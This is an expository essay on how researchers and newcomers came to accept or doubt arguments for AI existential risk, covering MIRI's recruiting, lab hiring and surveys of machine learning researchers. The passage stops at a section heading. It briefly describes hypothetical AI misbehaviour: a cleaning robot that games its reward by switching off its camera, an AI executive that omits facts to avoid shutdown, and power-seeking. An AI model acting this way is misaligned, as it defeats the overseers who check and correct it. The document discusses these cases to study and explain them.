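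He added, in a note on inferential distance, that many people who came across MIRI's writing found its outlook "pointlessly weird/silly/wrong" and never came back. Some of those who stayed gradually picked up the worldview over months. He hoped this happened because MIRI was right, but acknowledged that compelling but false ideas could have the same effect. His account fits the view that the argument is hard and takes time to absorb, but it fits equally well with the view that people adopt the beliefs of those around them.

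To reach engineers, MIRI ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The workshops lasted four and a half days and were open only to people who Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, thought were probably above its technical hiring bar. From February 2018 there were about nine a year, and later ones had around fifteen participants.

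One participant was Arthur, a French researcher in logic and automata theory who had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and then the Sequences. He applied in 2019, passed a programming quiz, had two one-hour interviews, and completed a paid two-day programming task for MIRI. He had told his interviewer that he had only skimmed MIRI's work and was not convinced that the risk was serious. MIRI invited him to a workshop before deciding on his application.

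Arthur spent part of the workshop asking staff why they expected dangerous AI soon. One told him fewer than ten breakthroughs remained. Arthur replied that progress can be fast without reaching any particular goal, and that the missing discoveries might take decades of research that no company would fund. A MIRI employee told him that such questions meant he did not really understand the risks. Half a week after the workshop, MIRI turned him down.

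Shlegeris replied to Arthur's published account, calling him a smart, good programmer who had done well on the two-day task. Shlegeris had guessed that Arthur would not suit MIRI immediately because of "his insufficient background in AI safety", but had invited him as a gamble. The workshop persuaded Shlegeris that his guess was right.

Arthur's case is almost a good test of whether difficulty keeps people out, because he knew logic and programming and still did not get in. But "insufficient background" could mean that he had read too little or that he disagreed, and neither man said which. Another reader thought Arthur had understood the arguments rather well and that MIRI had lost a clear thinker. If the staff took his doubts for ignorance, they were doing what Karnofsky had complained about in 2012. MIRI was also sending mixed messages, since in March 2019 it had told engineers they needed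 no prior familiarity with its research. The two accounts differ on some details, and Arthur accepted that he had misremembered parts of those days.

He might have been treated differently if he had been better known. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names one new recruit, Edward Kmett, a noted developer in the programming language Haskell. Kmett later wrote that he had attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with programmers like himself. He learned much of the background after MIRI hired him.

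For most applicants, the technical bar may have mattered more than the argument. The workshops had room for roughly 135 people a year, although not everyone came for a job at MIRI. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers in two years. It hired eight, with a ninth due to start. Shlegeris had expected to hire about ten engineers in the year after November 2018 and hired around five. One reason he gave was that MIRI had to be pickier about technical skill than he had first thought. He also described able people who chose other work. One had a comfortable, well-paid job and did not want the inconvenience of moving. Another, by contrast, rejected a step in the argument, because they thought human-level AI was unlikely within 30 years.

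### A book and an open letter

People in both camps could start from *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom, then at Oxford, published in 2014. It gave the classic argument in full in a single book by an established philosopher, so readers didn't have to go through hundreds of blog posts. Soares believed that it had changed who could take part. He wrote that in 1998 even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject talked about it confusedly, but that twenty years later a fourteen-year-old could avoid that confusion by picking up Bostrom's book.

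He also made the stronger claim that machine learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after its proponents could state it coherently, because good scientists can tell when someone's concepts are muddled. If he is right, conceptual difficulty had been keeping scientists away, and clearer writing brought some of them in. However, he gave no figures, and MIRI counted the clarification among its own achievements. Progress in AI could also explain the timing. In the same few years, computers learned to play video games from the screen and beat a champion at Go, which gave scientists new reasons to think about powerful AI whether or not anyone had improved the argument.

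In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that about 8,600 people eventually signed. It called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. People could sign it without accepting any argument about superintelligence, so the signatures are weak evidence that such arguments had spread. But the letter made the subject respectable, which may have mattered more to young researchers than another explanation of the risks.

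A grant from the Future of Life Institute later supported Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, while he worked on a paper that became the standard introduction to safety for machine learning researchers. Another grant paid for a one-off CFAR workshop for the same audience in 2016.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) about accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents to have a useful discussion, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

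- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an office free of visible mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should keep things that may belong to someone, such as a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out different ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
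- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices and now has to work on a factory floor, where its habits may be dangerous.

This version needs only the fourth of the classic argument's five steps, that designers find it hard to specify or instil the goal they intend. A reader can accept it without considering whether machines will ever outthink people, whether most goals give a machine reason to seek power, or whether a mistake might be irreversible. Someone who doubts any of those claims can therefore still accept this version.

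The paper also has prerequisites, as its treatment of side effects shows. One obvious remedy, penalising the robot for any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state, would make the robot try to prevent every change, including those made by other people. A better remedy compares the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but this fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box and suddenly doing nothing would mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for at most one bit on that measure, because the robot can only press it or not.

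A student of machine learning could follow the paper and start work on its problems. Nearly every problem came with suggested experiments, such as training a speech recogniser to flag when it is likely to be wrong about a new accent. A mathematician who had spent a year on set theory and provability would have found much of the paper unfamiliar. The new entry argument was shorter than the old one for everyone, and much closer to what people in machine learning, a large profession, already knew.

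According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought in July 2017 that the most valuable safety research also helped to solve present-day problems, and that people could pursue it like any other machine learning research. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by a DeepMind group, turned several safety problems into small computer games on which anyone could test a learning program, so a newcomer could contribute by getting a better score. The two programs the group tried learned to collect the visible reward well but failed where that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The group had expected this, since neither program had any means of dealing with the difference.

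MIRI did not think the new problems could replace the old ones. Soares argued that even if researchers made great progress on making current systems robust, an advanced system built along the same lines would still be too opaque to align. He also observed that many researchers chose their technical problems partly to strengthen the field and attract others to it. If that is true, the wish to recruit was already influencing what people studied. He did not name these researchers, and someone can choose a problem both because it attracts newcomers and because it is important.

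Amodei and colleagues listed MIRI under "Futurist Community" and described its work as more philosophical than their own. But the two groups had closer ties than the label suggests. Christiano, a co-author, had written some of the logic papers on MIRI's reading list. They also thanked Marcello Herreshoff, who became a research fellow at MIRI, and Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI in 2012. At least some of the people who presented AI risk without relying on superintelligence had come to the subject through arguments about superintelligence.

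### How the laboratories hired

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. By the time Wiblin interviewed Amodei for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), it had a billion dollars to spend and was among the most elite groups in machine learning. Amodei led its safety research, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had its own safety researchers, including Jan Leike. In 2018 Soares counted only four teams dedicated to technical work on AI alignment, at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, and a centre at Berkeley.

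The laboratories offered jobs at the centre of a fast-growing science, which might appeal even to a researcher who cared only moderately about the long-term risk. Because these jobs appeared at the same time as the easier argument in *Concrete Problems*, it is hard to credit the paper with bringing in the people who arrived after 2016.

Getting into the laboratories was difficult for ordinary professional reasons. The *AI safety researcher career review* said that the usual first step was a doctorate in machine learning at a good university, and that DeepMind would probably require one for research posts. MIRI required no degree. So although more people could accept the laboratories' argument, fewer had the formal qualification to work there. MIRI may have been more open to a self-taught programmer who was already worried about AI.

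There were exceptions. Chris Olah, who shared the lead authorship of *Concrete Problems*, had left university without a degree, worked on machine learning by himself and then won an internship at Google Brain. Daniel Ziegler prepared for his interview at OpenAI by reading from a list of 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. 80,000 Hours reports that he read one or two a day and rebuilt a handful of the systems, sometimes programming for 12 hours a day. Like Soares, who had spent months with the textbooks, Ziegler chose a published list, taught himself quickly and then proved that he could do the work, though he needed working code rather than mathematics.

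The advice on temperament was also similar to MIRI's. In 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike suggested that people hoping to follow him ask whether they became obsessed with puzzles and kept thinking about questions nobody knew the answer to, according to the notes to the interview. If the field attracted such people through both logic and machine learning, the demands of research explain it better than the length of MIRI's argument does.

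Much of this advice reached listeners of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism. The podcast presented AI safety as one of the world's most pressing problems, and its listeners had often heard the larger argument about AI risk before they heard about the jobs. Someone could join a laboratory's safety team without accepting that argument, but people who went looking for such a team were more likely to have accepted it.

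### Nine early entrants

Staff announcements, interviews and the papers themselves give some idea of who came in by each route.

| Person | Where they went | Earlier work or training |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Programming, then self-taught mathematics |
| Sam Eisenstat | MIRI | Pure mathematics, then Google |
| Marcello Herreshoff | MIRI | Google |
| Edward Kmett | MIRI | Haskell development |
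| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Speech recognition research, Google Brain |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | No degree, independent machine learning research |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | Self-directed study of deep reinforcement learning |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, later OpenAI | Doctorate on AIXI, then the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Papers on logic and probability, Berkeley |

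The two groups are less different than the reading lists suggest. MIRI's four include at least two programmers, and MIRI hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff from Google, where Amodei and Olah had also worked. At least four of the nine had therefore worked for the same large employer of technical people near San Francisco, as we would expect if location and professional contacts strongly affected who entered the field.

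Leike and Christiano do not fit this division. Leike wrote his doctorate on AIXI, which is on MIRI's list, and spent a short time at Bostrom's institute in Oxford before joining DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* follows his move from that theory to experiments that train a model on people's feedback. Christiano helped write papers on how a formal system might reason about its own truth, and by 2018 he was at OpenAI. Their training in abstract theory did not keep them out of machine learning laboratories, and both moved on from the kind of work they had started with.

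Nine people are far too few to support a percentage, given that MIRI alone expected to have 20 research staff by early 2020. They are also not a random sample. They are visible because they wrote well-known papers, their employers announced their arrival, or their careers were interesting enough for a podcast. Olah's lack of a degree drew attention because it was unusual. Staff pages also leave out whether a person believed the argument before applying, which matters most here. Rejected applicants rarely appear in any public record, and Arthur's case is known only because he wrote about it.

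## 2022 to 2025: testing the arguments on machine learning researchers

Arthur's case rests on one applicant's memory of a few days. From 2022, a handful of people tried to learn how machine learning researchers in general react to the arguments for AI safety. Most of the researchers they studied had written conference papers and had no tie to AI safety. These researchers already had much of the technical training that a laboratory's safety team would require, so if they rejected the arguments, a lack of skill was unlikely to be the reason.

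### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed 97 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Doctoral students were the biggest group, and 57 of the 97 worked in the United States.

Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to replace every human job, then put two arguments to the interviewees, using the example of an AI chief executive. The goal argument is that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The designers may tell the chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but they will find it hard to express "without exploiting anyone" mathematically. The shutdown argument is that such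 a system will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or held back. If people must approve the chief executive's plans from a one-page memo, it may achieve more by leaving things out. The goal argument is roughly the fourth step of the classic argument, and the shutdown argument is roughly the third.

| | Goal argument | Shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some kind of answer | 95 | 91 |
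| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |

The rows overlap because people changed their minds as they talked. At least 18 called the goal argument both valid and invalid. Gates counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which is generous. If a single "invalid" had counted as rejection, at most 39% would have accepted the goal argument and at most 44% the shutdown argument. Someone other than the interviewer sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

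Fewer people accepted both arguments. Among the academics, who made up most of the sample, 44% did. If people's answers to the two had been unrelated, we would expect about 35%, based on the rates in the table (0.58 × 0.60). If everyone who accepted one had also accepted the other, the figure would have been close to 60%. This rough comparison suggests that real listeners fall between the two extremes in the worked example at the start. Some people drop out at each step, but those who accept one step are more likely to accept the next.

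About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the narrower term for getting systems to do what people intend. Of the 55 people who accepted the goal argument, 30 had never heard of alignment. A little over half of those unfamiliar with the term accepted the argument, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who knew it. Many people with this training could therefore cover the inferential distance in one conversation, without reading the Sequences or *Superintelligence*.

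The people who disagreed had mostly followed the argument too, judging by their reasons. Some expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, or to catch faults in testing. Some pointed out that people also have conflicting goals, and that society copes. A common answer to the shutdown argument was that nobody would design the system's objective that way. These interviewees trained machine learning systems for a living, but their technical knowledge had not removed an objection that listeners who know nothing about the field tend to raise at the fourth step.

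Just over a fifth of the researchers rejected the first step, thinking that AI able to do every job would never arrive, usually because they could not see it growing out of current methods. They were less likely to accept either argument, and Gates came to regard belief in such AI as close to a prerequisite for concern. But of the 30 people who ruled it out at some point, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation. The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and this objection has probably lost more support since then than any of the others.

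### Which researchers agreed

Theorists did not find the arguments easier than their colleagues did, which suggests that abstraction was not the main obstacle. Of the 16 interviewees who worked on mathematics or theory, 56% never called the goal argument valid, compared with 30% of the roughly 20 who worked on reinforcement learning. The two groups hardly differed on the shutdown argument (44% and 42%). One explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches a prerequisite for the goal argument, since anyone who designs rewards has probably watched a program exploit a bad one. But the gap would have closed if four theorists had answered differently, and Gates considered the comparisons between specialities too chaotic to trust.

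People who worked or studied at more highly ranked universities also tended to accept both arguments more. The rank correlation was −0.37 among 67 academics, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. It is negative because the best university is number 1. The probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance was about 0.002, but that figure isn't adjusted for the several hundred relationships the analysis covered. With that many, one correlation of this size would not be very surprising even if none of the relationships were real. If this one is real, it could mean that stronger researchers follow the arguments better, or that people at Berkeley, Stanford or Oxford are more likely to have friends who worry about AI.

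### Agreeing and acting

About five months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of those who replied (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve (15%) had taken some new action in their work because of the interview.

The interviews had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have become more interested in those months anyway. Researchers only had to answer yes or no to the question about action, and a "new action" could be anything from a remark to a colleague to a new project. They may also have wanted to please a friendly interviewer. Still, their answers are some evidence that an hour of argument can change what a few researchers do.

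During the interviews, Gates asked 55 of the 97 researchers whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and another 13 showed some interest. The 12 people who later acted had all either said no or given no answer, and almost all were new to the idea of alignment. Eleven of the 13 interested people replied to the follow-up, and none had done anything new. That may be bad luck, since even if each had a 15% chance of acting, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the eleven did. Even so, expressing interest in the interview was a poor guide to what someone would do.

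Accepting the goal argument did not predict interest in alignment research any better. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who had not accepted it. Gates usually skipped the question about interest with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so the doubters who did answer were probably the friendlier ones. In a more representative sample, acceptance might well have predicted interest.

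Almost all the interested people wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive to work on alignment. They asked where alignment research overlapped with their existing skills. Those who declined tended to say that they had other priorities and skills, or that they would need to see the problem in present-day systems. A researcher who accepts the argument still has to finish a thesis and satisfy a supervisor, and a better explanation of instrumental convergence doesn't change that.

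In early 2021, the support organisation AI Safety Support surveyed people who were already interested in AI safety, and they described similar practical needs. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the academics among them were much keener than people in industry on reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. Unlike a job advertisement, which helps only people who have already decided to work on AI safety, a reading list may help people follow the argument.

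### Eight introductions

Gates next tried to find out which versions of the case researchers liked. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study in which about 28 authors, picked at random from three machine learning conferences, read or watched eight introductions. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined order of preference and the session that included each introduction.

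| Place | Introduction | Session | Minutes planned for the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, blog posts on how AI changes as it grows | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk about the 97 interviews | 6 | 45 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers | 1 | 30, shared with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 | 30, shared with Bowman |
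| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on current research | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, why alignment could be hard | 4 | 30 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 3 | 30 |

Gates and Bowman had similar ratings, as did Schulman and Russell. Steinhardt's lead was also small. His posts averaged 5.7 for how much people liked them, compared with 5.4 for Gates's talk. A reader of the study calculated that if people's opinions of the two were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Gates and Burns did no significance tests themselves.

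Carlsmith's talk and Cotra's introduction were near the bottom of the table, though both were popular in effective altruism. Carlsmith's talk presents much the same chain of premises as his report, and Cotra also argues at length that a trained system could become dangerous. The conference authors complained of philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. Few of these complaints concern length, and longer introductions did not consistently rate lower. People spent about as long with Steinhardt, whose introduction was rated higher, as with Carlsmith, and the introduction with the longest session was the second favourite. If difficulty lowered the ratings, it probably came from thin evidence and strange conclusions.

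But the study could not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of order. Everyone went through the material in the same order, and the three introductions they liked least were in sessions 3, 4 and 5. They may have been tired by then, or a bad impression of Carlsmith's talk may have affected how they saw the next two. Giving each person the material in a random order would have dealt with this.

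The participants also knew who had written each text. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were all established AI researchers, whereas Carlsmith is a philosopher. In the discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader suggested swapping the names on the texts to see whether readers find the same claim deep from a respected colleague but speculative from a stranger. Gates agreed that status was probably important but doubted there would be the money or the volunteers to test it. Gates's own text came second even though Gates was not an AI researcher, which is slight evidence against the importance of status, but the participants knew that Gates was running the survey.

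The content differed as well. Another reader pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before. Gates conceded that the study had compared different messages as well as different presentations. It also measured approval, and several readers wished it had measured how far each text changed people's minds. An introduction can be popular because it leaves out the part that people resist. If recruiters choose it for its popularity, they may attract newcomers who have never considered the conclusion that worried the recruiters.

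### Knowing the words

Neither of these studies establishes how much machine learning researchers already knew. Field (2025) tried to measure this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Around ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field carried out the project.

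Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Same, academics only | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |

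Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The low figure for it is unsurprising, since few people outside the circles that read him need the term.

The study's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, which makes them look less informed than they were. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% knew at least a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

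People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Field asked about machine learning terms for comparison, and 43% of these experts were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them presumably do this every week. Something similar seems to be true of instrumental convergence. Most respondents did not know the term, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is the third step of the classic argument or close to it.

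Field found that the people who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed with the second statement, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, too little to support Field's description of the link as strong.

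Even this weak link may not mean that learning the terms makes people worried. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, and people who take jobs in the field pick up its language within weeks. The safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation. They disagreed far more than the others with the statement that the risks are overstated, and Field's group averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with it. If the correlation between being a safety researcher and knowing the term "instrumental convergence" were 0.5, the two together would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 across the whole sample, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's views.

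It is easy to read too much into such figures. Field also found that people who knew Markov random fields, an older technique for modelling how many uncertain quantities depend on each other, were more likely to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, larger than the correlation between that opinion and knowing either alignment or instrumental convergence. This is probably because a certain kind of training or a certain generation of researcher goes with both, not because studying Markov random fields makes people complacent.

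### Four short readings

Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, which avoided the problem of people choosing what to read. One was Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the worry about alignment. Another came from an old warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Field had drawn these statements from objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews.

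People who read about the risks became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers liked Russell's text best, but it didn't change their views any more clearly than the other texts did. Field took this as a sign that experts hold settled views of AI, either as a tool that people control or as an agent that people may not control.

The experiment was too small to settle that. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each text, which was enough to detect only a large effect. The reading took less than five minutes, about a tenth of the time Gates spent with each interviewee. The texts also differed in subject, tone and author, so even if one had clearly persuaded more people than the others, that would not have shown whether easier arguments are more persuasive.

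Respondents' written comments were much like the complaints that Gates and Burns collected. One found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. These readers understood the author's claims and wanted better support for them.

### Thousands of authors

A much larger survey gives a better idea of how common such reactions are. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced system will do exactly what it is asked, even when people meant something else. Of these, 54% thought this was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems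 in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

Here a short argument was enough to persuade most respondents that the problem was important, but it gave them no particular reason to change their research. Gates had noticed the same thing in conversation. Some may have thought the work could wait until more advanced systems existed, and others may have thought nobody knew how to make progress on it.

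The summary covers only the fourth step. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. If one step is the main thing that puts researchers off, the claim that capable systems will seek power is a good candidate. But these respondents were predicting real products in a particular year, and they might have accepted the claim as a general tendency.

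Since the previous survey in 2022, the first step of the argument had become easier to accept, but researchers' estimates of the danger had barely changed. In little over a year, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median respondent put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe at 5% in both surveys.

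Grace and colleagues reported that respondents who had thought more about the risks tended to rate them higher. A reanalysis of the 2022 answers, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, found the same pattern, and also found that people who had thought more wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Both samples are much larger than Field's, but the pattern has the same weakness, because researchers who find the argument alarming on first hearing will probably think about it more afterwards than those who find it silly.

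In the same survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Field, by contrast, attributed doubt about these risks to unfamiliarity with AI safety.

### An evening at Harvard

A survey at a public lecture in March 2026 measured both exposure and persuasion on the same night. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 people gave before and after. Few were machine learning specialists, half worked outside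 universities, and 13 were retired.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. The organisers asked about earlier exposure only after the event, and the hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

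Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the arguments gave no higher estimates than those who had read a little. This seems to contradict what Grace and colleagues found, but the difference could come from who chose to attend. The audience's median estimate before the talk was around 50%, ten times the median for AI researchers in 2023, though the Harvard question may have pushed answers up by telling people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who knows little about AI risk but attends a lecture with that title is probably already worried. Newcomers and well-read people in the audience could therefore give similar estimates even if reading about the arguments generally makes people more worried.

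Newcomers changed their views the most, although they had the least background knowledge. An hour was enough to make the case more convincing to this audience, as it had been for many of Gates's interviewees. People who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again. The ten self-described experts may also have found Kestin's counterarguments more interesting than Soares's case.

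The speaker co-wrote the study, and people answered the second set of questions right after hearing him, when some may have felt pressure to agree. They answered anonymously, so nobody can follow up with the nine newcomers who raised their estimates, as Gates did with the interviewees, to ask what they did next.

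## 2022 to 2024: are the people who accept the argument better judges of it?

Nearly all people who work on AI safety accept some version of the argument's conclusion, and they have usually studied the argument for much longer than the machine learning researchers who doubt it. Their agreement may not be a good reason for outsiders to defer to them, though, because people who study the argument and find it weak seldom go on to work in the field.

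### Sempere's doubts

The forecaster Nuño Sempere set out this worry in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, and was objecting to people who put the chance of one within their lifetimes at 80% or more.

Sempere thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for the risk, while no community had put as much effort into arguments against it. A newcomer who reads everything available will therefore find the case for concern better developed, whichever side is right. A fellow forecaster Sempere quotes compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so apologists have a reply ready for every common objection and can sincerely feel they have won the debate. The forecaster added that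 defenders of evolution once compiled similar replies to creationists, so a one-sided literature can still be right.

The imbalance affects conversations too. Newcomers doubt the argument for different reasons, and a practised advocate can answer each of them. Suppose an advocate wins ten of these conversations, giving one answer in each, and each answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If the answers are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

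Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, such as the case for a land value tax. In theory, the tax does no economic harm, because nobody can respond by producing less land. But somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and that step may cause harm. He suspected that the classic argument had similar gaps. The versions he had absorbed seemed to be about something like AIXI, or a much stronger Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules. He was unsure which of the old worries applied to systems that learn from data. He agreed that an arbitrarily powerful machine would be dangerous, but doubted that one could infer much from this about the machines of the next few decades.

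He suggested that forecasters separately estimate how likely it is that the argument's concepts are good enough to support its reasoning. Suppose the argument gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, but a forecaster is 60% confident in its concepts and would put the chance at 10% if they were inadequate. The overall estimate is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%, which is much lower than 80% but still high.

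Doubters also leave, because someone who hears the case and puts the danger at one in a million will not spend years in the field arguing against it. The forecaster whom Sempere quotes gave the examples of neuroscientists who think the relevant abilities are out of reach, engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect things to turn out safe by default. Their objections may sound weak because they have never worked on them, and might be much stronger after years of effort.

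### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied in the comments that selection is ordinary. He wrote that people presumably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, and nobody finds the longer ones harder to judge as a result. He thought that after decades of debate about AI, selection usually meant a reader needed a few more minutes on Google to find the other side's arguments. He also thought an imbalance of effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.

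Sempere replied that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue that he was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a post in which he had argued against extreme pessimism, but another commenter noted that this was one post against a large body of writing about the risks. Bensinger had already conceded that people put shallower effort into counterarguments, the kind they make to win an argument at the water cooler. This weakens his point about Google, because a search can only find objections that somebody has developed.

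Bensinger had a better answer on incentives. MIRI's founders wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and their friends were technology enthusiasts, so it was against their interests to decide that it was dangerous. Peter Thiel supported them because he thought they were optimists, and according to Bensinger, he stopped within a few years because they had become too gloomy. Bensinger also argued that the most important selection effect works in the other direction, because machine learning is a far larger profession whose members have an incentive to believe their work is safe.

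The point about incentives is strongest for the people who accepted the argument earliest. Bensinger himself wrote that by 2023, people in effective altruism had financial and social reasons to seem fairly worried about AI, because its leaders and largest funders were. Someone who lost a donor by becoming worried in 2002 therefore gives better evidence than someone who gained a donor by becoming worried in 2022. Bensinger thought most people in the larger profession preferred to avoid the subject, and their silence doesn't provide the missing counterarguments.

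His main claim was that people can examine the arguments directly, without worrying about who produced them. That is the right aim, but apologists also believe they have done this. Bensinger said that the idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounded "really weird" to him, and that thinking about it for a long time and having friends to discuss it with had helped him weigh it better. Sempere had noticed that people's estimates of the risk tend to rise when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Both men were describing how company affects belief. Bensinger thought it helped people get past a superficial reaction, but Sempere thought it would make people accept many kinds of unusual belief, true or false.

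### Fifty people out of a thousand

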